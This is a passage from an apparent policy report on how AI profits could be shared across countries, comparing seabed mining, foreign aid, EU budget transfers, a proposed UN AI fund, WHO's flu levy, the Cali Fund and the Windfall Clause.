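The case for agreeing early, for states as for firms, is that people will accept fairer terms before they know who will have to pay. The history of the deep seabed gives this some support. The General Assembly accepted the principle of sharing just three years or so after Pardo's speech. But states took another 12 years to write the convention and 12 more to revise it. The members still haven't agreed on a formula for sharing revenue, and they have had little reason to hurry because there has been no money to divide.

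Countries also had a good idea of who would gain from seabed mining. By the 1970s they had taken sides on seabed issues, with nearly all the developing countries in a bloc called the Group of 77, according to *The common heritage of mankind* (1993). The United States passed its own mining law two years before the convention was ready. The seabed is therefore an imperfect test of whether states will agree to share gains when they don't know who the winners will be, and the United States, the largest economy, stayed out of the convention anyway.

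Article 82 is evidence for a different explanation, that states agreed to share because they got something valuable in return. Governments could already see which countries had wide continental shelves and might have to pay. Those countries accepted the obligation in exchange for the right to the oil. Canada's promise to pay for Bay du Nord suggests that such a deal can last, though Canada hasn't yet had to pay anything.

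A treaty on AI profits would have trouble offering the same exchange. The United States already has the power to tax its AI companies and doesn't need other countries to recognize that power. It might want other things, such as open markets for American AI or a steady supply of chips, but other countries would have to offer these as part of the deal.

### Where AI profits differ

Nobody owned the nodules when governments declared them common heritage, whereas AI companies have shareholders who expect the profits. Sanders tries to establish a similar common claim by arguing that the models depend on everyone's writing and photographs. Countries make a related claim to genetic resources and pathogens from their territory. But even people who accept Sanders's argument could disagree about how much of the profit comes from the training data and how much from the companies' own work.

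Minerals are also easier to charge for than AI profits. An inspector can weigh a ship's cargo of nodules and look up the price of nickel, and nobody can move the mine to a country with lower taxes. An AI company's profit depends on accounting rules and on where it records its income. But other countries have more control over an AI company than over a ship in the middle of the Pacific, because the company wants to sell to their citizens.

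Delay would do much more harm with AI. Any unmined nodules will still be on the seabed if the Authority takes another ten years to agree on a formula, but if governments take that long to agree on how to share AI profits, the companies will already have paid out or reinvested a decade of them.

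## Payments from government to government

Rich governments already send money to poorer ones every year, so host states could share the gains from AI without a new tax or a new kind of treaty. How reliable the payments would be depends on what obliges governments to make them. Each government decides how much foreign aid to give, but members of the European Union owe their contributions by law, and a court can rule against a member that pays too little.

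### Aid and the 0.7% target

In 1969 a commission led by Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, proposed that rich countries give 0.7% of their national income in aid by 1975, or 1980 at the latest. The UN General Assembly's *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970) included the figure, but governments promised only their "best efforts" to reach it, according to Development Initiatives. The United States, the main host state for AI companies, has never accepted the target. According to the OECD, it supported the general aims but said it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables.

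Sweden reached the aid target of 0.7% of national income in 1974, and the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark followed by 1978, according to Devex. In 2025 only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) exceeded it, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The 34 donors in the OECD's aid committee gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their income. At 0.7% they would have given about $470 billion.

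Unlike most countries, Britain wrote the target into law, in the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*. But a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and nobody can take the government to court over it. Britain cut its aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021 and plans to cut it to 0.3% in 2027 to pay for defense.

Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 after inflation, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three-quarters of the total fall. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts another fall of 6.9% in 2026. On a slightly different measure, it projects that aid will fall to 0.21% of donors' income by 2028.

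Aid won't necessarily grow if AI makes the donors richer. The OECD puts economic growth in 2025 at 1.7%, but aid still fell by nearly a quarter. The extra income went to other things, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reports in *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) that defense was one of them.

A country that depends on aid can do little when donors cut it. About 60% of Malawi's health spending is funded from abroad, and the OECD expects donor governments' direct health aid to Malawi to halve between 2024 and 2026.

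Aid also depends on more than need. Donors spent $23 billion of the 2025 total on refugees at home. Including money from EU institutions, much of it in loans, Ukraine received $44.9 billion and all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion. There were good reasons to help Ukraine, but poor countries far from any war that matters to donors have little reason to expect that donors would distribute AI money very differently.

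### How the European Union gets its members to pay

EU governments agree on a budget for seven years at a time. Every member has to consent to it, and each must also approve, under its own constitution, the rules for raising the money. After that, no government can decide each year whether to pay.

Customs duties on goods from outside the EU fund part of the EU budget, and smaller amounts come from value-added tax and a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging. Members cover the rest, which is most of the budget, in proportion to their national income. If the rest comes to €100 billion, a country with 20% of the EU's income pays €20 billion, before any discount it has negotiated. The whole budget is only about 1% of members' combined income.

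Roughly a third of the EU budget goes to "cohesion" spending, mostly in poorer regions. A region counts as less developed if its output per person is below 75% of the EU average. The EU can pay up to 85% of the cost of a project there, compared with 40% in a rich region. Rich countries also get money back, for example for their farmers and researchers, so the net transfers are much smaller than the budget. Germany, the largest net contributor, typically pays in more than it receives by 0.3% to 0.6% of its national income. Some of the poorest members have had net gains of 2% or more of their national income in a year.

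The EU's Court of Justice matters even to a country that has left the EU. In 2022, after Britain had left, the court ruled that the country had failed to collect and hand over enough customs duty on cheap Chinese clothes and shoes. Britain paid about £2.3 billion. It still had a trade agreement and many other dealings with the EU, so refusing could have cost it more than the bill.

Members also get a shared market and a vote on its rules in return for their money. Norway isn't a member but pays for access to the market. Under the current agreement, Norway and two much smaller countries are giving about €3.3 billion to the EU's poorer members, and Norway is providing nearly all of it.

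Repeated bargaining keeps governments willing to pay. The same governments regularly negotiate over farming, trade and other matters, so a member that withheld its contribution would soon need a favor from the countries it had cheated. A member that thinks it pays too much can also bargain for a better deal, as Britain did in 1984, after which it got back about two-thirds of its net contribution each year.

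| | Foreign aid | EU budget |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount | Each donor, usually every year | All members together, for seven years |
| What happens if a government doesn't pay | Other governments and charities criticize it | It owes interest, and the European Commission can take it to court |
| What the payer gets | Goodwill and influence | A shared market and a vote on its rules |
| Size | 0.26% of donors' income in 2025 | About 1% of members' income, most of which returns to the payers |

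The EU's system makes payments more reliable, but not necessarily larger. Germany's aid in 2025 was a little over half a percent of its national income, about as much as its net payment to the EU in a year when that payment is high. But Germany cut its aid by 17.4% that year, and it could not have cut its EU contribution that much on its own.

No court has similar power over the United States or China, and neither country shares a market with poor countries on terms like the EU's. A promise by either to share AI revenue would therefore be much more like aid at first.

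### Three ways to send the money

In GovAI's report on benefit sharing, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues describe several ways to share the financial proceeds of AI. Companies could fund cash transfers directly, as they might under a Windfall Clause. Host states could tax AI profits and increase their aid budgets. This is the simplest option because the tax offices and aid agencies already exist. Governments and companies could also set up a global AI development fund that makes grants. The AI Growth Bond, which would pay dividends from AI shares to other countries, would act as a kind of insurance, because the shares would gain value when AI was harming workers most.

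The best choice depends on the motive. A government that wants to speed up growth and reduce poverty should send money to the poorest countries and let them choose how to use it. If the aim is technological self-determination, meaning that a country can develop and regulate technology without depending on foreigners, the money should go to local computing and training. A host state with geopolitical aims would pay its allies and attach conditions. Dennis and colleagues include all three motives, but a fund that tried to serve all three would have trouble deciding whom to pay first.

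They also list five challenges for any kind of benefit sharing, which apply to money in different degrees:

- It may be redundant, because markets may spread the gains anyway.
- It may be intractable, because governments and companies would have to act against their own interests. This is the most serious problem for money, and the record on aid supports it.
- It may increase risks by putting dangerous systems in more hands. Cash is safer than chips or models in this respect, though a government could use it to buy either.
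- Other geopolitical goals may get in the way. A host state might prefer to leave the money with its leading companies so that they stay ahead.
- The payer may use it for coercion.

Someone also has to decide who gets the money within each country. If outsiders pay individuals directly, they make choices that would normally belong to the country's government. If they pay the government, politicians may divert the money.

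### How much it would raise

If the United States and China each transferred 0.7% of national income to other governments, the United States would pay $224 billion a year and China $140 billion, based on national incomes of roughly $32 trillion and $20 trillion. The American payment would be nearly eight times what the country gave in aid in 2025.

If host states instead passed on 10% of the tax they collect on AI profits, the transfer would be 2.1% of those profits at the US corporate tax rate of 21%. Nvidia's pre-tax profit of roughly $331 billion a year would provide about $7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would add nothing while they make operating losses.

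| Source | Yearly sum | For each person in the poorest tenth of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the tax on Nvidia's current profit | $7 billion | $8 |
| 10% of the tax on AI profits of $1.5 trillion | $32 billion | $38 |
| 10% of the tax on AI profits of $6.4 trillion (5% of GWP) | $134 billion | $164 |
| 0.7% of American national income | $224 billion | $273 |
| 0.7% of American and Chinese national income | $364 billion | $444 |

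A tenth of the US tax on AI profits would match the old aid target, 0.7% of today's American income, only if those profits reached about $10.7 trillion a year, or 8% of GWP. The target is therefore far more ambitious than it sounds. It would also bring in money if AI made the whole economy richer through low prices and nobody earned a windfall.

A different advantage of the share of tax over the 2020 Windfall Clause is that the amount it raises doesn't depend on how many firms earn the profit. On profits of $6.4 trillion, it would raise $134 billion, whereas the Clause would raise $51 billion from ten firms with equal profits and about $1.04 trillion from a single firm.

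### The UN's plan for an AI fund

The UN (2025) set out a much smaller scheme in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a report by Secretary-General António Guterres. A Global Fund for AI would help countries that have hardly begun to use AI, often because they lack reliable electricity, internet connections or trained staff. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would pay for a basic level of computing, data and skills in each country, so it would share the means of using AI more than the profits from it.

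The report suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries over two to four years. Guterres asked for the full $3 billion in a February 2026 speech and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the UN. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest that much in less than a day and a half.

All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and charities would provide most of the money, and technology companies might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require donations on $6 trillion of transactions.

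One option, modeled on the vaccine bonds that have helped pay for immunization in poor countries, would bind governments for longer. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay a set amount each year for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank arranges for investors to lend against those pledges, and the donors' payments gradually repay the investors. At an interest rate of 4%, pledges of $300 million a year for 15 years could raise about $3.3 billion immediately. A later government would find it harder to cancel such a pledge than to cut an ordinary aid budget, because cancelling would break a legal commitment that investors were relying on.

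The fund has made slow progress. In July the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said governments wouldn't set it up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Guterres was still calling for the fund in mid-September (dpa-AFX, 2026, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*), and no government appears to have pledged money to it. He is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The fund would also depend on many of the donors that are cutting their support for the UN. The United States cut its core contributions to the UN system by 87.2% in 2025.

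A related project, a UN-supported network that will share AI training and expertise, needs less money. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centers for the network, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

### What governments have asked for and offered

African governments have made the largest request. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, they resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The UN report warned that several recent announcements of this kind didn't identify where the money would come from.

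| Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | African AI fund | Goal set in 2025 |
| $3 billion | UN Global Fund for AI | Target, with no known pledges |
| $1 billion | AI projects in Africa | Promised by the United Arab Emirates in 2025 |
| $100 million | American program for AI in developing countries | Promised in 2024 |
| $100 million | AI for development in Africa | Promised in 2023 by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners |

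The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, provides more than two-thirds of all aid from the OECD's donors. Its leaders promised in June 2025 to expand AI partnerships with developing countries, but didn't set a sum. The G20 also includes China, India, Brazil and other large developing economies. Its leaders backed an AI initiative for Africa at their November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States boycotted. The United Arab Emirates, a guest, made its $1 billion promise there. The United States took over the G20 chair for 2026 and chose lighter regulation, energy and new technology as its priorities.

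A UN committee vote in late November 2026 showed a similar divide. Russia proposed a resolution on AI that called for wider access for developing countries and warned against letting a handful of companies and states monopolize the technology, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). It passed 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

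The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU objected to the draft over procedure and the treatment of particular technologies, not over sending money abroad, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take part properly in the UN's next meeting on AI. If governments can't fund that participation, a fund worth billions is probably a long way off.

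The United States objects to global governance of AI in principle. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This position doesn't rule out American payments to other countries, but it makes a fund under UN control unlikely while this administration is in office.

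### Why a host state might pay

Dennis and colleagues argue that a host state could gain from paying other governments, even if its voters care little about people abroad. The strongest reason to pay is safety. A carelessly built AI system in one country could help an attacker in another, so a host state has reason to want the same safety rules everywhere. But other countries may prefer to ignore the rules if this helps their own AI industries.

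Suppose a country could earn $1 billion a year by letting developers work there without safety checks, and the added danger costs the United States an average of $5 billion a year. Any annual payment between those sums, in return for requiring the checks, would leave both better off. If the United States pays $2 billion each year, but only after inspectors confirm that the country has complied, both sides would rather keep the agreement than leave it. The agreement would then be self-enforcing, meaning that it holds without an outside authority to compel either side.

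However, payments like these would go to the countries that could do the most damage, and the poorest countries can't build advanced AI. A country might even start a risky project to be paid for stopping it. China would benefit from the extra safety whether or not it contributed, so the United States and China could each wait for the other to pay. Money may also be unnecessary. The Center on International Cooperation reported that the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September.

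Sharing could also slow a race between states, because a country that can count on part of the winner's gains has less reason to take risks to catch up. The Windfall Clause works this way in Bova and colleagues' model. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing technology could instead speed up the race, because it might bring a lagging country close enough to compete. Cash would help that country catch up less directly than chips or model designs would.

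Host states also want customers and allies. If the United States paid for electricity and internet connections in Kenya, American companies would probably get some of the money back in sales. Washington also relies on other governments to enforce its restrictions on chip exports to China, but the ones it needs most (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) are not poor. Lower-income countries would have more to bargain with if many of them acted together and asked for payment in return for access to their markets, as the EU does with Norway.

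Goodwill is the weakest of these reasons, at least for the United States. Aid has long been a way to earn goodwill, yet the country cut its aid by more than half in a single year.

### When payments become pressure

If a payment gives a host state influence, the host state can also threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues describe how this might happen without anyone intending it at first. A country comes to rely on foreign AI or foreign money to run its public services, and the host state later demands a policy change as a condition of continuing. A host state could also create the need itself, by restricting the export of a technology that would have spread anyway and then offering to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions.

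Safety conditions can also preserve the advantage of the leading countries. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted limits under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that made the world safer, but the treaty also kept them behind the countries that already had the weapons. A poor country might accept limits on its AI research in return for money, then lose the money when its industry is already years behind.

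A payment is still better than nothing if the recipient can afford to lose it. Losing it is most dangerous when the country has built hospitals or hired teachers on the assumption that the money will continue. This is a reason to save part of the money or spend it on things that last, but not a good reason to refuse all of it.

The EU also uses money as pressure, but under rules that its members made together. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary because of concerns about corruption and the rule of law. The European Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion, but the governments settled on the lower figure in the same talks in which Hungary gave up its vetoes of the global minimum tax and a loan to Ukraine. Hungary could bargain because it had a vote, and it had already been able to challenge the rules in court, although it lost.

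A poor country receiving AI money from the United States or China would have neither protection. A fund could provide some protection by paying according to a fixed formula, giving recipients seats on its board and collecting pledges for many years at once. But a host state pays partly to gain influence, so the more a fund protects its recipients, the less reason the host state has to contribute.

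## Levies that states agree and companies pay

Governments can also agree on a levy that companies pay straight into an international fund, so no legislature has to vote each year to send the money abroad. One such levy, which governments agreed in 2011, has raised $350 million from companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests. Another, for companies that use genetic data from nature, began in February 2025 and had raised $10,588 by 10 November 2026. Neither levy is legally compulsory, so legal obligation does not explain the difference in what they raised.

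### The flu network and its bill

Flu viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples and data on which strains are spreading. They get both from a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, coordinates. Under WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, companies that use the network owe a yearly cash payment. Those that receive its virus material are also supposed to sign a contract to share products or other benefits.

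The cash payment comes to $28 million a year for all the companies together, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. This is half of what the network cost to run in 2010. To divide the bill, WHO asks each company to place itself in one of 23 bands according to its average yearly sales of flu products. Each band has a weight. A 2016 review for WHO explains that a company's payment depends on its own weight and the sum of all the weights, which implies a proportional split:

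- Company's payment = $28 million × company's weight ÷ sum of all companies' weights

If the weights add up to 400, a company with a weight of 20 pays $1.4 million. If a rival with a weight of 40 stays off the list, the sum falls to 360 and the same company pays about $1.56 million. Each payer therefore has a reason to make sure its competitors pay too.

WHO uses a yearly questionnaire to identify which companies must pay. A manufacturer owes money if it has used the network's materials, services or information in the past 15 years, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026). In 2015 WHO contacted 256 companies and institutions, got 90 replies and identified 39 payers. Some diagnostic test makers used the network only occasionally and thought it unfair to pay every year.

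Companies began paying in 2012, before agreeing on a formula with WHO (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO plan for pandemic flu proceeds with questions*, 2013). Several vaccine makers gave more than $14 million and an antiviral maker gave $4 million, according to IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation. The industry then helped design the formula, which the 2016 review credits for much of the companies' willingness to pay.

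By July 2016, 30 of the 32 companies that owed money for 2013 had paid, as had 38 of the 42 for 2014. WHO has since collected 97% to 99% of the bill for every year from 2013 to 2021, according to its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023). But many companies pay late, and only about half of the 2022 bill arrived within the year.

The bill has also stayed at $28 million while the network's costs have grown. The 2016 review estimated them at about $122 million, using complete figures from only 19 laboratories. If that rough estimate is right, the companies are paying for less than a quarter of the network instead of half. The framework allows the payment to rise with costs, but WHO still asks for the original amount.

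Up to a tenth of the money pays for running the scheme. Of the rest, 70% goes to preparing countries for a pandemic and 30% to a reserve for when one starts. WHO has supported 86 countries, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. One project helped 48 countries approve vaccines faster, and 47 of them had authorized a Covid vaccine by June 2021, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* plan for 2024 to 2030. In the 2009 flu pandemic, 22% of the countries eligible for vaccines through WHO didn't authorize or accept them. The project may have helped, but governments also had much stronger reasons to hurry during Covid than in 2009.

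### A tenth of the vaccines

The contract for sharing products is legally binding, unlike the cash payment. WHO's *SMTA 2* requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, the maker can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, and reserve another 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. The percentages can vary between 5% and 20% to leave room for negotiation.

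By September 2016 only four of the 32 vaccine makers had signed. WHO had started with the largest, so even these contracts, together with those for antiviral drugs, covered 350 million doses of vaccine. By mid-2023, 14 of 32 vaccine and antiviral makers had signed, including all six large ones but only one of the 16 small ones. They had promised more than 420 million doses of vaccine, enough to give one dose to about 5% of the world's people. WHO now estimates that the promised vaccine amounts to about 11% of future pandemic production.

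There hasn't been a flu pandemic since 2009, so no company has had to deliver these doses. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, argues that the contracts protect access to virus samples better than they protect the benefits that are supposed to follow. A company may first have to fill orders from governments that bought vaccine in advance. Even if it has signed a contract to supply doses, the country where its factory stands may block their export. The 2016 review therefore recommended that governments commit to allowing these exports.

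WHO can suspend a company's access to virus material if the company refuses to sign the contract, but it is reluctant to do so because the company might then be unable to make a vaccine that people need. It begins with letters and meetings, then approaches the company's government and senior managers. By 2016 this had helped advance negotiations with two manufacturers. In 2019 WHO's members also made the contract harder to avoid by clarifying that a company may have to sign even if it uses the material only indirectly, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

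### The Cali Fund

Scientists can read the genetic code of a plant or microbe and put it in an online database. A company abroad can then use the code to develop a drug without a physical sample. Older rules about sharing the benefits of biodiversity mostly cover physical samples, so the country the plant or microbe came from may get nothing.

In 2024 governments created the Cali Fund, named after the Colombian city that hosted that year's UN biodiversity conference, to collect money from companies that use genetic sequence data. A company should pay if it uses the data directly or indirectly and exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The contribution is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, described in the governments' decision as "an indicative rate", according to Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*. At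 least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The two rates give the same amount when profit is 10% of revenue. A company with a higher profit margin pays less if it chooses the revenue rate. The 15 largest drug companies would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results, according to a study by Zero Carbon Analytics cited in UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. One percent of their combined profits of about $161 billion would be $1.61 billion, so the study's figure evidently reflects the cheaper option.

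| | Money | Payers |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the end of 2025 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Received by mid-October 2026 | $7,085 | 3 |
| Received by 10 November 2026 | $10,588 | 5 |
| Amount governments hoped for | $1 billion a year | Not specified |
| Estimate if every eligible company paid | $3.65 billion a year | 21,690 |
| Estimate with uneven payment and use of data | $929 million a year | Not specified |

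The first figure comes from the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The fund had earned $7 in interest, paid $10 in fees and given no money away. The two estimates are from the London School of Economics, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). All five payers are small companies.

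### Why the money didn't come

The simplest explanation is that companies can use the data without paying. The three main databases, based in the United States, Europe and Japan, are free and have 34 million downloads a year. Only 16% of their sequences list a country of origin. The Cali Fund's designers sensibly based the payment on the size of the company rather than tracing each sequence to a user, but this means a company loses nothing by not paying.

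Governments haven't added their own penalties or rewards either. No country has a law that encourages companies to contribute, and none is discussing one, according to Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet, in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI adds that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. This is the free-riding problem again, and it is hard to solve when a levy has thousands of possible payers.

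Companies also object that after paying the Cali Fund they might have to pay again in Brazil, India and South Africa, which each have their own rules on paying for biological material. Britain, Chile and Germany are among the governments trying to fix this with a principle of paying once. Governments haven't agreed on which kinds of data count. The payment applies to a company's total revenue or profit, but the drug industry points out that not every medicine depends on such data.

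These are reasonable questions, but they don't explain why the companies haven't paid even a small part of the amount while waiting for answers. Astrid Schomaker, who heads the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention, called the receipts disappointing but said companies need time to get used to a new fund and trust it, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. But the flu companies paid $18 million in their first year without a formula. More time may not help much unless the rules change, and in October 2026 governments postponed those decisions until their next biodiversity conference, in 2028.

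### The unfinished pandemic agreement

Governments are now trying to extend something like the flu contracts to other diseases. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, each participating manufacturer should donate at least 10% of its vaccines, treatments and tests to WHO as it makes them during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would reserve up to another 10% at affordable prices (Munoz Tellez, 2025). But governments left the details, including which manufacturers would take part, to an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them.

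They missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and the new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't ratify the agreement until then, so no manufacturer owes anything under it yet.

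The main dispute is over how freely companies should get the data. Richer countries want scientists to have quick and easy access. Covid supports their case, because Chinese scientists put the virus's genome in a public database in January 2020 and vaccine developers could start work at once. But many poorer countries then had to wait for the vaccines. Some want a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).

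The African Group has proposed going further by letting countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data and requiring a manufacturer to sign one agreement for access and another with WHO to share the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. This would give poorer countries something to withhold, but it could delay work by days or weeks at the start of an outbreak, when lost time does the most damage. A single registration that lets a scientist start work immediately would avoid most of that delay, as long as the contract took effect automatically.

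Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates saw their positions moving closer in September, and that a few saw no reason to rush. Waiting makes sense for a developing country, because accepting an open database now would leave it little to bargain with later.

### What made companies pay

| | Flu network | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
| What companies use | Viruses, laboratory services and data | Genetic data |
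| Can a company get it without paying? | WHO can suspend virus material if a company won't sign a contract | Yes, free of charge |
| Payers | 39 in 2015 | Up to 21,690 |
| Amount | $28 million in total, with an invoice for each company | A suggested percentage |
| Contract | Binding for products, but not for cash | None |
| Received | $350 million | $10,588 |

GSK and Sanofi's vaccine arm had both signed flu contracts by 2016, but neither company had paid the Cali Fund by November 2026, though both say they support its aim. The schemes themselves therefore probably explain the difference more than the companies' attitude to sharing does.

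Control over the viruses is the clearest difference, although its effect on payment is indirect. WHO's formal power is to withhold virus material from a company without a product contract, and the 2016 review found that it could enforce the cash payment only through negotiation and embarrassment. But a vaccine maker expects to need the network for as long as it sells flu vaccines, so it has good reason to avoid a dispute with WHO over the payment.

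The short list of payers also helps. WHO can telephone 39 companies and ask each government to press the ones that haven't paid, and the companies can check on each other. Nobody could do this with 21,690 companies. Invoicing for a named amount also helps, because managers have to decide whether to refuse it, while they can put off deciding about a suggested rate.

Another possible explanation for the flu levy's success is that companies pay little. If 39 companies share $28 million, each pays about $720,000 on average. The 15 largest drug companies would owe the Cali Fund an average of about $50 million each per year. Their combined bill for one year would be more than twice what the flu levy has raised since it began. The flu levy is therefore good evidence that companies will pay a modest bill to stay on good terms with a supplier, but much weaker evidence that they would pay a share of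 a windfall.

### What AI companies need

No international levy on AI companies exists, so any account of what would make them pay one has to rely on analysis. The payers would be easy to identify, because a few companies earn most of the money. Dividing a fixed amount among them would also be easy. If Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had to provide the $3 billion that the UN wants for its AI fund, in proportion to their latest revenue, Nvidia would pay about $2.4 billion, Anthropic $420 million and OpenAI $210 million, or roughly 0.5% of each company's annual revenue.

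The harder part is finding something that the companies need and that somebody willing to charge for it controls.

| What companies need | Who controls it | How a company might avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in a country | That country's government | Leave a small market, or ask its host state to retaliate |
| Data | Governments, hospitals, publishers and others | Use data it already has |
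| Advanced chips | Nvidia, TSMC and the governments that regulate them | Very difficult for a leading developer |
| Public contracts | Each government, for its own purchases | Give up the contracts |

Chips are the closest equivalent to the flu virus because leading developers need them, only a few companies can supply them, and they are easy to count. But the most important suppliers are in the United States and Taiwan. The US government could make Nvidia's customers pay into an international fund, but it could already send AI money abroad through taxes if it wanted to. Taiwan's government has some power over TSMC, but it relies on American support for its defense and is unlikely to use that power against American companies.

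Other countries' most useful leverage is access to their markets. A government could require any AI company above a certain size to sign a contract with an international fund before selling in the country. The Cali Fund has no such contract. The fund could collect no more than the market is worth to the company. If ten countries together bring a developer $1 billion in profit a year, it would leave rather than pay $2 billion. This limit would rise with the company's profits, so the countries could charge more in a windfall if the contract set a percentage instead of a fixed sum like the flu levy's.

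A government that blocked an AI company would hurt its own people and businesses, much as WHO would hurt the people it serves if it cut off a vaccine maker. The threat to block a company is more believable if customers can switch to a similar product. American and Chinese developers now compete in many countries, so a government could exclude a developer that refused to pay as long as another had signed. The United States might respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes, but tariffs would be harder to use against a large group of countries.

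Governments would probably struggle to charge AI companies for public data, even if the public deserves a share of the gains because its writing trained the models. The companies already have copies of much of this data, and governments can't take them back. The Cali Fund shows how little people pay for data they can download for free. Governments and hospitals could still charge for data that isn't online, such as medical records or recordings of less widely spoken languages. This might raise useful sums, but companies could probably do without most of that data, and patients would have a right to object.

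Public contracts would be the easiest place to begin. A government can choose its suppliers without asking any other country, so it could make payment into the fund a condition for bidding on large AI contracts. UN agencies already refuse to buy vaccines that haven't passed WHO's quality checks, and they could set a similar condition for the AI services they buy. A developer that earned little from these customers would not bid. The United States government is potentially the largest customer, so a scheme without it would have to depend on the combined purchases of many smaller customers.

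## Few firms or many states: the two routes compared

A company can promise money to people abroad without a vote in any legislature. A government can make the company pay even if it promised nothing, but may then keep the money at home. O'Keefe and colleagues weighed these advantages in 2020, in reply to the objection that states should simply tax a windfall. They also supported taxes and didn't intend the Windfall Clause to replace them, but thought the clause might work better in some circumstances.

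### The case for a promise

Proponents of commitments by firms doubted that governments would tax AI profits and spend the proceeds around the world, whereas a company can decide for itself what to give away. Events since then partly support this view. The United States withdrew from the treaty on sharing taxing rights, while OpenAI and Anthropic both announced shares for public purposes. But no leading AI company has signed a contract to pay out a fixed share of its profits, and more than 60 countries have adopted a minimum tax on large companies, so governments can evidently tax together if each keeps what it collects.

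A donation can also earn goodwill that a tax payment doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues found an early example in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made large profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried that these profits would lead to criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

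Fear led the company to make a real offer, but voluntary giving may raise only modest sums. Companies that use the flu network pay its $28 million yearly bill. Much larger payments have been suggested for the use of genetic data from nature, but these have raised almost nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues also expect an early promise to resist lobbying better than a late tax. A company with a windfall could spend enormous sums to stop legislators from taxing it, but by then it would already have signed the Clause. OpenAI's profit cap is evidence against this, since it ended after six years without paying the public anything. Early promises by states are no safer, because governments weakened the seabed mining rules before anyone had mined.

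O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a tension in the lobbying argument. They predict elsewhere that the public would turn against a company that kept a windfall, and the backlash might defeat the lobbyists. They don't claim to know which side would win, but they argue that the fight would waste resources, so an agreement that avoided it could leave everyone better off.

Their best argument is that a clause can name the whole world as its beneficiary, while a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. Every other country would have to find its own way to tax the company, and some couldn't. A clause can also pay for whatever does the most good per dollar, while governments often choose expensive programs at home over cheaper ways to save lives abroad. If governments turned out to spend the money better, the distributor could give it to them.

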